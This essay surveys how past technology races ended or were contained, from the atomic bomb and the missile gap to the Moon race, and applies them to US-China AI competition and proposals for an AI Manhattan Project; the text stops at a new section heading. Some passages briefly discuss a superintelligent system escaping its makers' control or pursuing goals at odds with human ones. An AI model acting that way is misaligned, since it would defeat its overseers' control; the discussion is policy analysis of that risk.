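# How past technology races ended or were contained, and what that suggests for AI

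## Why technology races are dangerous and how they can end

In a technology race, rivals, usually states or firms, hurry to develop a powerful technology because each fears what will happen if another gets it first or gets more of it. Well-known examples are the battleship building of Britain and Germany before 1914, the American effort to make an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the American and Soviet nuclear build-up after the war. Researchers and officials now also describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, with American and Chinese companies competing to train the most capable models.

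Racing can bring useful inventions sooner, but it becomes dangerous when competition leads developers to accept risks they would otherwise avoid. A race-driven risk period is a time when this happens. It may last a few years or several decades, and it can end while the race continues if the rivals find a way to compete without the added danger.

Some people who worry about AI look to earlier technology races for guidance. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before and can inform work on military AI. Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on developing, testing, holding or using weapons. They rely mostly on the nuclear case but acknowledge that no historical analogy fully captures AI.

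### Dual-use technology and the security dilemma

Many technologies that set off races are dual-use, meaning they have valuable civilian uses as well as dangerous or military ones. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. The two uses can be even closer with AI, because a model that finds software flaws helps both engineers who want to fix them and intruders who want to exploit them. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of this danger in September 2026, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

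Dual use makes a race harder to stop, since a ban on the weapon may also deprive people of the benefit. It also makes a rival's intentions harder to read. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have formed partnerships with AI companies to build military applications on frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time). A foreign government that watches an American company train a larger model therefore cannot tell whether the model will be used for an office assistant or a command system, and it will probably be used for both.

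Uncertainty of this sort feeds the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. Steps that one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. Suppose a government builds missiles purely to deter an attack. Its neighbour cannot be sure of the motive, and misplaced trust could be fatal, so it builds missiles too. The first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both have spent a great deal to end up less secure, though neither wanted a war. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, added in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and when defensive tools look the same as offensive ones. The second condition tends to hold for dual-use technologies.

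### Arms races, races to an invention, and commerce

People use the word "race" for different kinds of competition. In an arms race, rival states enlarge or improve their forces to counter each other. The race has no finish line because each state is trying to be strong relative to its rival, which can always build more. The danger is that the race makes war more likely, or worse if it happens.

A race to invent something ends when one team succeeds, and that team gets most of the reward. The danger comes largely before that point, when a team skips tests because a competitor might be a month behind. The invention can also start an arms race, as the atomic bomb did.

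In ordinary commercial competition, several firms can prosper at once, and those that fail lose money. Firms cut corners here too, but customers can leave, courts can award damages and regulators can withdraw a product. These checks work tolerably when a bad product harms a limited number of people and someone can be made to compensate them, but they work poorly when the harm is so large that no one survives to claim compensation.

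AI development has elements of all three kinds of race. Companies sell subscriptions, armed forces adopt the models, and some developers hope to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. This mixture affects which remedies can work, because navies can agree on a number of battleships, but laboratories racing towards the same invention have nothing comparable to count until it exists.

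### A model of the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a short mathematical model to explain how competition makes people reckless even when they would all rather be careful. They designed the model for races to build AI, but say it also fits other technology races where reaching the goal first brings a large advantage.

There are *n* teams racing to build an AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner builds the AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Here *s* is the winner's safety level, so the losers' precautions do not reduce the risk.

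A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, and winning at that level is worth about *s* − *d* to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader succeeds, *s*, times the value of that success to the runner-up, 1 − *e*. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* − *d* is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies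 to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it is therefore *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

With a lead of *d* = 0.2 and full enmity, *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity, the dislike of losing, falls to *e* = 0.25 while the technology and the lead stay the same, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.6 to win, but it has no reason to do so because it already expects 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6 by staying put.

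In another version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Reducing safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the reduction also adds a little danger in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), again with a ceiling of 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with µ, because cutting safety does little to improve a team's chances when ability decides the race.

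In a third, intermediate version, each team knows only its own capability. The table gives the probability of disaster in all three versions, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for µ = 2. At that value, the spread in ability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
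|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Comparing the columns shows that information can make a race more dangerous. Two bitter rivals take full precautions when they know nothing, but run a risk of about 42 per cent when they can see each other's progress. A leader that knows a competitor is close has reason to take risks, while a team without that information cannot tell whether taking a risk would decide the race. Knowing nothing is never riskier than knowing more in this model, although public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both µ and enmity are low. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and sharing discoveries to lower *e*, and they concede that secrecy gets in the way of trust. But openness also shows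 everyone how small *d* is, which can encourage the risk-taking it was meant to reduce.

The model is too simple for its percentages to be forecasts. It has one finishing line, one possible disaster and no law or government. It treats teams' capabilities as independent, whereas real rivals copy one another. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, which is too strong where customers want reliable products and some safety work makes products more reliable. Its conclusions about whether each factor raises or lowers the risk still hold, as does its basic result that teams can all end up taking a risk none would have chosen alone, even if none of them is wicked or foolish.

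### What it means to end or contain a race

A technology race ends when rivals stop trying to outdo each other, and it is contained when they still compete but within limits that lower the danger. Britain and Germany ended their battleship race. The United States and Russia contained part of their nuclear competition through New START, a treaty that capped their warheads until it expired in February 2026. Containment can lapse, and ending a race does not eliminate the technology.

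Past races suggest seven routes to one outcome or the other:

- One competitor wins, by getting so far ahead that it can afford caution or that the others give up.
- The rivals put the technology under common ownership, so that nobody is left to race against.
- They negotiate limits on how much each may build, or on which kinds.
- They stabilise the competition, removing what is most likely to turn a crisis into a catastrophe and leaving the rivalry in place.
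- One side stops, because it has run out of money, changed its aims or lost faith in the weapon.
- Countries that control scarce materials or machines restrict the supply, which keeps the number of competitors down or slows them.
- The developers themselves pause until they understand the danger better.

Several of these correspond to a quantity in the model. A decisive win makes *d* large, while common ownership and restricted supply reduce *n*, the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues consider merging teams the most useful way to reduce *n*, and suggest that friendlier teams could also agree to leave the equilibrium, which is in effect what parties to a treaty do. Even sworn rivals can have reason to sign one. Fujimoto and Benz trace arms control to the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that one side's loss in war is not always the other's gain, so adversaries can have outcomes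 that both want to avoid.

### The competition in frontier AI

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese firms build competitive models. The three American companies are close on Artificial Analysis' composite index of test results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). China's distance from the frontier is harder to measure. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, a score of 46 when the leader had 58. That was the highest score for an open-weight model, the kind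 anyone can download, although Moonshot had not yet released it. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In early 2026 it estimated that open-weight models from any country were four months behind closed ones on average.

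None of these leads is secure. The top score on the index rose from 58 to 65 within weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than its predecessor, so a single release can add more than the three points that separate first place from second. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by September, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. The US government also accuses Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their models to imitate American ones. Where that works, a leader's progress also helps its rivals catch up. Nobody can convert index points into the model's *d*, but the leads are small and everyone can look up the rankings. This is closest to the version of the model with public capabilities, in which a small lead adds little safety unless enmity is also low.

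### The dispute over the label "arms race"

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that claims of an arms race are often false because the supposed rival is behind or isn't racing at all. Their examples include American fears of a German atomic bomb and of a Soviet lead in missiles. Acting on a false claim leads to what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up that poorly matches the state's security situation. Belfield and Ruhl accept that racing is sometimes justified, but they want states to have good intelligence about the other side before they start.

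They think this error is especially likely with AI, because software may be harder to verify than traditional military hardware. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who points out that a state can fake AI advances fairly easily and so provoke others into spending heavily on capabilities that may be unattainable. They also dismissed the more excited warnings of an "AI gap" with China. They wrote that the United States and its allies dominated the supply chain for semiconductors, high-impact research and talent, and that more than 85 per cent of Chinese PhD students in the United States stayed on after graduating.

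That last part is out of date, because China is now plainly racing the United States. In the Associated Press report that ABC News carried in September 2026, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". According to Gul, the food-delivery company Meituan released a strong model in June that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

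The warning about misperception has held up better. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in its index in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. An official could have thought China was almost level or far behind, depending on which version of the index they had seen.

It is also uncertain whether the United States and China have the same goal. According to Gul, American companies are making long-shot attempts at AGI, while China focuses more on practical applications and on spreading the technology through its economy. This is a broad generalisation about dozens of firms, and Chinese leaders have called for faster AI development as well as for control of its risks. But if it is roughly right, the competition for customers and rankings is real, while China may not be racing the United States to AGI.

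## Winning the race: the atomic monopoly and rivals who were not racing

The most obvious way for a race to end is for someone to win. If one competitor is more careful or more decent than the others, racing can look responsible, because holding back would let someone worse win. Many scientists thought this way about Nazi Germany in 1939, as some people in Washington and Silicon Valley do about China now.

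Their argument needs four premises:

1. There is a real rival, which is trying to build the same thing and could succeed.
2. The better side can get ahead by racing.
3. It can stay ahead for long enough to make use of the lead.
4. It can turn the lead into lasting safety before the technology or the race causes a disaster.

A country that races without a real rival takes risks for nothing, and one that wins a lead of only a few months may not have time to use it. American nuclear history is a good test of this argument. Between 1939 and 1961, the United States won a monopoly on nuclear weapons once and hurried three times to beat a rival that was not racing.

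### Germany's abandoned bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that gives nuclear weapons their power. By the end of April 1939 Germany had a secret nuclear project in its war office, as Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). So there was good reason to worry by August, when Albert Einstein, at the urging of the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to warn President Franklin Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible.

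The American government responded feebly for three years, spending about $15 million. When Britain sent a report explaining how to make a bomb, the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The serious effort, the Manhattan Project, began in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the work received the highest priority. Ord calculates that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three. At its peak in 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people and cost 0.4 per cent of the country's GDP.

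Germany's leaders decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942, about three months before Groves's appointment. German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the materials and workers for other things. A small group kept experimenting with reactors but had not produced a self-sustaining chain reaction when Allied troops arrived in 1945.

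The Allies could probably have learned some of this earlier. Ord finds it surprising that they spied so little on the German programme, since fear of a German monopoly was a key reason for their own. They worked hard to sabotage the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for German reactors, but did much less to find out what the reactors were for. Agents looked for evidence during the invasion of Italy, but the large search began only after D-Day, in June 1944. That November, captured papers showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

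Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the project soon afterwards because its original purpose, deterring Hitler, was gone. Almost everyone else stayed. By then the project had other purposes, such as ending the war with Japan and impressing the Soviet Union. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, the future secretary of state, arguing that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. The United States went on to use the bomb against Japan, which had never come close to building one.

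### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American officials made a similar mistake about the Soviet Union twice in the 1950s. From 1954 to 1957, intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviet air force had only about 30 of its new M-4 bombers in 1956. Soviet factories made 93 in all, and the aircraft lacked the range to reach the United States and return.

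The missile gap came next. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. He did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect a pension.

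Then satellites photographed the launch sites. According to Ellsberg, by the autumn of 1961 analysts had found four Soviet ICBMs, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, while the United States had about forty. The formal intelligence estimate was more cautious, at 10 to 25 launchers, but either number was far below what people had feared. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Ellsberg also took the low number as evidence that the Soviets were not bent on a surprise attack, because a government that was would have built as many missiles as it could during the few years when an attack might have worked.

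The United States kept building missiles after learning the truth, and had deployed a thousand Minutemen by 1967. In October 1961 an American official announced publicly that the Soviet Union was far behind, which humiliated Khrushchev. Soviet weakness in long-range missiles was probably one of his reasons for sending shorter-range ones to Cuba a year later. The Soviet Union then began a real build-up, partly in response to the American one, and overtook the American number of ICBMs around 1970.

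Haydn Belfield, who with Christian Ruhl warned against false claims of arms races, thinks the Manhattan Project and the missile sprint mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. Belfield suggests that the atomic bomb came perhaps a decade early and the ICBM build-up about five years early. Had the bomb arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, the chances of controlling it might have been better. The people responsible were often clever and well-meaning, and Belfield sees the sense of secret insight and urgency at RAND among people who now worry about AI. They too might persuade themselves that an enemy is about to build AGI first, and then push for a national sprint against a rival that is not sprinting. Belfield advises checking that the race is real and being wary when people insist on secrecy, and advises experts not to give up their influence too easily.

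The dates are guesses. Britain had worked out the principle of a uranium bomb by 1941 and might have built one without American help, though not quickly. It is also unfair to judge the scientists of 1939 by what Germany decided in 1942. Even a one-in-ten chance that Hitler would have the only atomic bomb justified a lot of effort to prevent it. The criticism is much stronger for the years after 1942, when the Allies were spending as fast as they could and hardly checking how far their rivals had got.

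Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked with Ellsberg at RAND, pointed out that American forecasts during the 1960s had repeatedly put future Soviet missile numbers too low. In the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons, partly because it wrongly believed the United States was cheating. These cases show that the other side is sometimes racing.

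This history supports spending money to find out whether a rival is racing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any government-led effort to build AGI devote significant intelligence resources to assessing China's actual progress. Analysts could use power-grid data to estimate how much electricity Chinese data centres consume, track chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important organisations and researchers. This work would cost very little compared with an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

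### Four years of monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was then the only country that had one. Its leaders disagreed about how long this would last. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, thought a capable country could catch up in three or four. As late as July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, eight weeks after that estimate.

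Groves had counted on the uranium supply. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore, but lower-grade ore is common, and Soviet troops found more uranium in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, said the German uranium brought forward his first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year.

Spies also helped the Soviet Union. It obtained a summary of the British bomb report in September 1941, around the time American scientists first saw the report's contents. In March 1943 it learned that reactors could produce plutonium, an easier material for a bomb than enriched uranium. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and Soviet engineers copied the design for their first test. One Soviet participant said the material from spies totaled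 about 10,000 typed pages.

Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to Ord. If so, perfect security would have extended the American monopoly to 1950 or 1951. Spying shortened the monopoly by a fifth to a third, but it would have been short anyway. Perhaps the most valuable secret was that a bomb could work at all, because a government that knew this could expect a huge investment to pay off. The United States revealed it by bombing Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union immediately enlarged its programme.

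To keep its monopoly for longer, a country would have had to stop others by force, and some Americans and Britons proposed this. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking early. In September 1950, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The monopoly had ended by then, but the American lead was still large.

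American leaders rejected preventive war for practical and moral reasons. The country had only about ten bombs in 1946. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that it would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without forcing a surrender or stopping the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. Officials reviewing American strategy in April 1950 agreed about the military prospects and added that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. That September, President Truman said publicly that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

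The monopoly did not give the United States much influence over Soviet behaviour either. The 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy failed. Before it had an atomic bomb, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The American bomb may well have deterred worse, but nobody found a way to use the four-year monopoly to make the world safe after it ended.

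### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, American officials argued over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos, unanimously advised against rushing into it. Most of them thought the United States should never make such a weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, two physicists on the committee, wanted to ask other countries to promise not to make one either. The physicist Edward Teller and others replied that a Soviet hydrogen bomb would be intolerable if the United States had none. Truman reportedly asked his advisers only whether the Russians could build it. When they said yes, he decided he had no choice and announced the programme in January 1950.

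The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. It weighed about 80 tons, so it was not a usable weapon. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion but got most of its energy from fission. It tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The American lead was therefore between nine months and three years, depending on which Soviet test is counted. The dates in this table come from Ord and show how long the other early nuclear powers took to follow.

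| Country | First fission bomb | Years after the US | First fusion bomb | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 or 1955 | 1 or 3 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

Every country except France was closer behind the United States with the hydrogen bomb than with the atomic bomb, because they had already trained the scientists and built the industry.

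Defenders of Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb can cite Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet one and later became a dissident. Sakharov wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness and gone ahead regardless. Soviet scientists had started work on a hydrogen bomb before 1950. If Sakharov was right, the Soviet Union really was racing, and holding back would have been risky. But racing gained the United States very little time, and within a few years each country could do far more damage to the other than it could when Truman decided.

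### A race with a finish line

The race to the Moon went much better for the winner. In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man there and bringing him back by the end of the decade. The Soviet Union did not commit to a landing until 1964, and its giant N1 rocket failed in all four of its test flights. The race ended when Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, because only one country could be first. The Soviet government eventually cancelled its programme and denied for years that it had existed. The United States made its last landing in December 1972, and in 1975 American and Soviet crews docked their spacecraft in orbit.

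Haste did lead to deaths. A fire killed three American astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, and the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died that April in a spacecraft that engineers knew to be faulty. But the danger was mostly to people in the two programmes. The winner gained prestige, which it could keep without further effort, and the Moon landing left the loser no less safe than before. A country had little to gain from reaching the Moon second, unlike the second country to get the atomic bomb, which gained a great deal.

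AI is more like the bomb in this respect. An article in Lawfare argues that a race implies a finish line, whereas militaries steadily accumulate dangerous AI abilities with no end point. It adds that AI knowledge leaks so readily that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. Some people believe the finish line is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every kind of thinking. The best-known proposals for an American sprint depend on that belief.

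### Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The idea had supporters in the industry. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

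Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for winning the race in an essay of June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give whoever had it complete military dominance, so a Chinese lead could mean permanent dictatorship. He argued that an American lead could make the technology safer, because the United States could use some of its lead time for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In October 2024, Amodei proposed a similar plan in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority, restrict its rivals' access to chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they cooperated. In terms of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, both plans are meant to make the leader's advantage large enough that it can be cautious without being overtaken.

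*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, this case's assumptions that ASI would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know it. It then argues that, if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

The first danger they discuss is war. A nuclear-armed rival that expected ASI to disable its deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The rival might refrain if it could steal the results and keep up, but then the United States would have no lead. It might also refrain if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. Or it might refrain because it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

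The other two dangers would remain even without a war. A system strong enough to defeat every army could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. A decisive advantage requires the system's abilities to grow very fast, which is also when control would be hardest. If the makers kept control, a handful of people in one company or agency would hold overwhelming power over their own country, so an American project meant to protect liberal democracy from China could end liberal democracy in the United States.

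Katzke and Futerman admit that a rational government might race anyway. Suppose a government thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own ASI, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if the government holds back. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build. But an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese ASI to 5 per cent would reverse the choice. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but does not want to hold back alone.

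In their numerical example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text describes the situation given here.) Let *p* be the probability that the rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent, so even slight trust would be enough.

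This result depends heavily on valuing winning alone at 2. A government that is confident of controlling its ASI might value it at 9, and would then hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it valued winning alone at more than 10, it would do better to race whatever its rival did, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but supporters and opponents of racing disagree largely because they would assign different values to winning alone.

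Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share the conclusion but are less sure that a race would provoke an attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power's data centres over something that looks harmless. The 1940s partly support this view. The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project and stole secrets from it but did not attack it, and the United States did not attack the Soviet project either. Rendall and colleagues still think a government might risk war if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, much as Kennedy did over missiles in Cuba.

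Rendall and colleagues also ask how the United States would use the lead Aschenbrenner envisions. It would have to frighten China into accepting its safety rules or disarm China, which is close to what American leaders decided they could not do to the Soviet Union in 1949. The United States would also have to want safety rules, and they say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

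Keeping the lead may be the weakest part of the plan. Ord estimates that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would leak key ideas between two months and two years after each breakthrough, and concludes that safety research can't wait until the leader is almost finished. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said in a joint report this November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Stealing a whole model could be worse than anything Fuchs did, because Soviet engineers who had a bomb design still needed reactors and plutonium, which took years. Someone who copied an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it.

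### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

The journalist Derek Thompson often hears people in the AI industry argue that America cannot slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Many of them begin by saying they are not experts on China, he reports in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026).

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, writes in a chapter called "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke explain that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and thought that American companies were racing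 one another to AGI and using China as the excuse.

Such an excuse has precedents. According to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun its own Manhattan Project for AGI, as he sought billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Companies have since used the Chinese threat to argue against safety laws and for looser copyright rules and more defence spending. Their interest in the story is a reason to want evidence from China itself, though it does not make the story false.

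Much of that evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. Chinese officials did not mention AGI or superintelligence in their main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy. In the March 2026 Five-Year Plan, they promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. A co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's wrote the Transformer article, so the two accounts are not independent. In September 2026, VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* similarly described Chinese officials as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's different focus partly to government policy and partly to constraints on the industry.

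Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the government's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though they have had far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In June, Chow reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", as jacquesthibs recounts in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The same post offers the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

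AI companies in the US and China are racing, but no one has produced good evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. The evidence could be missing because the project is secret, and the CIA did misjudge the Soviet bomb by years. But a secret AGI project would need enormous data centres and many chips, and China's leading laboratories still publish models for anyone to download. In the 1940s, Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known scientists stopped appearing in the journals. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy on that scale in AI.

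But China's leaders are no longer ignoring the subject. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could go through an "intelligence explosion", develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown, and it may not reflect a change of policy. A government that believes this warning could seek an agreement or start its own sprint, and Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that American talk of winning will push China to sprint.

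## Common ownership: the plans of 1946 for atomic energy

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it could not keep that lead for long. It offered to give up the lead on condition that no other country gained one. Under its proposal, an international body would own the world's uranium and every plant able to make material for a bomb, so that individual countries would have no means of racing to build bombs. The Soviet Union did not accept, and the body was never set up.

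The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had argued for international control before there was a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate. Bohr wanted scientists to exchange information freely and nations to have some guarantee of common security, but he did not work out how to achieve either. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Roosevelt, who disliked contradicting people to their faces, let Bohr leave believing the meeting had gone well. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so secrecy protected less than the two leaders supposed. It also delayed negotiations until after one side had the weapon.

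In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed with Britain and the United States to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the American government needed a proposal to present to it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, headed a committee that gave most of the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public electricity company, chaired the group. Robert Oppenheimer provided the expertise in physics, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After seven weeks they produced a report, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

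### Why inspection was not enough

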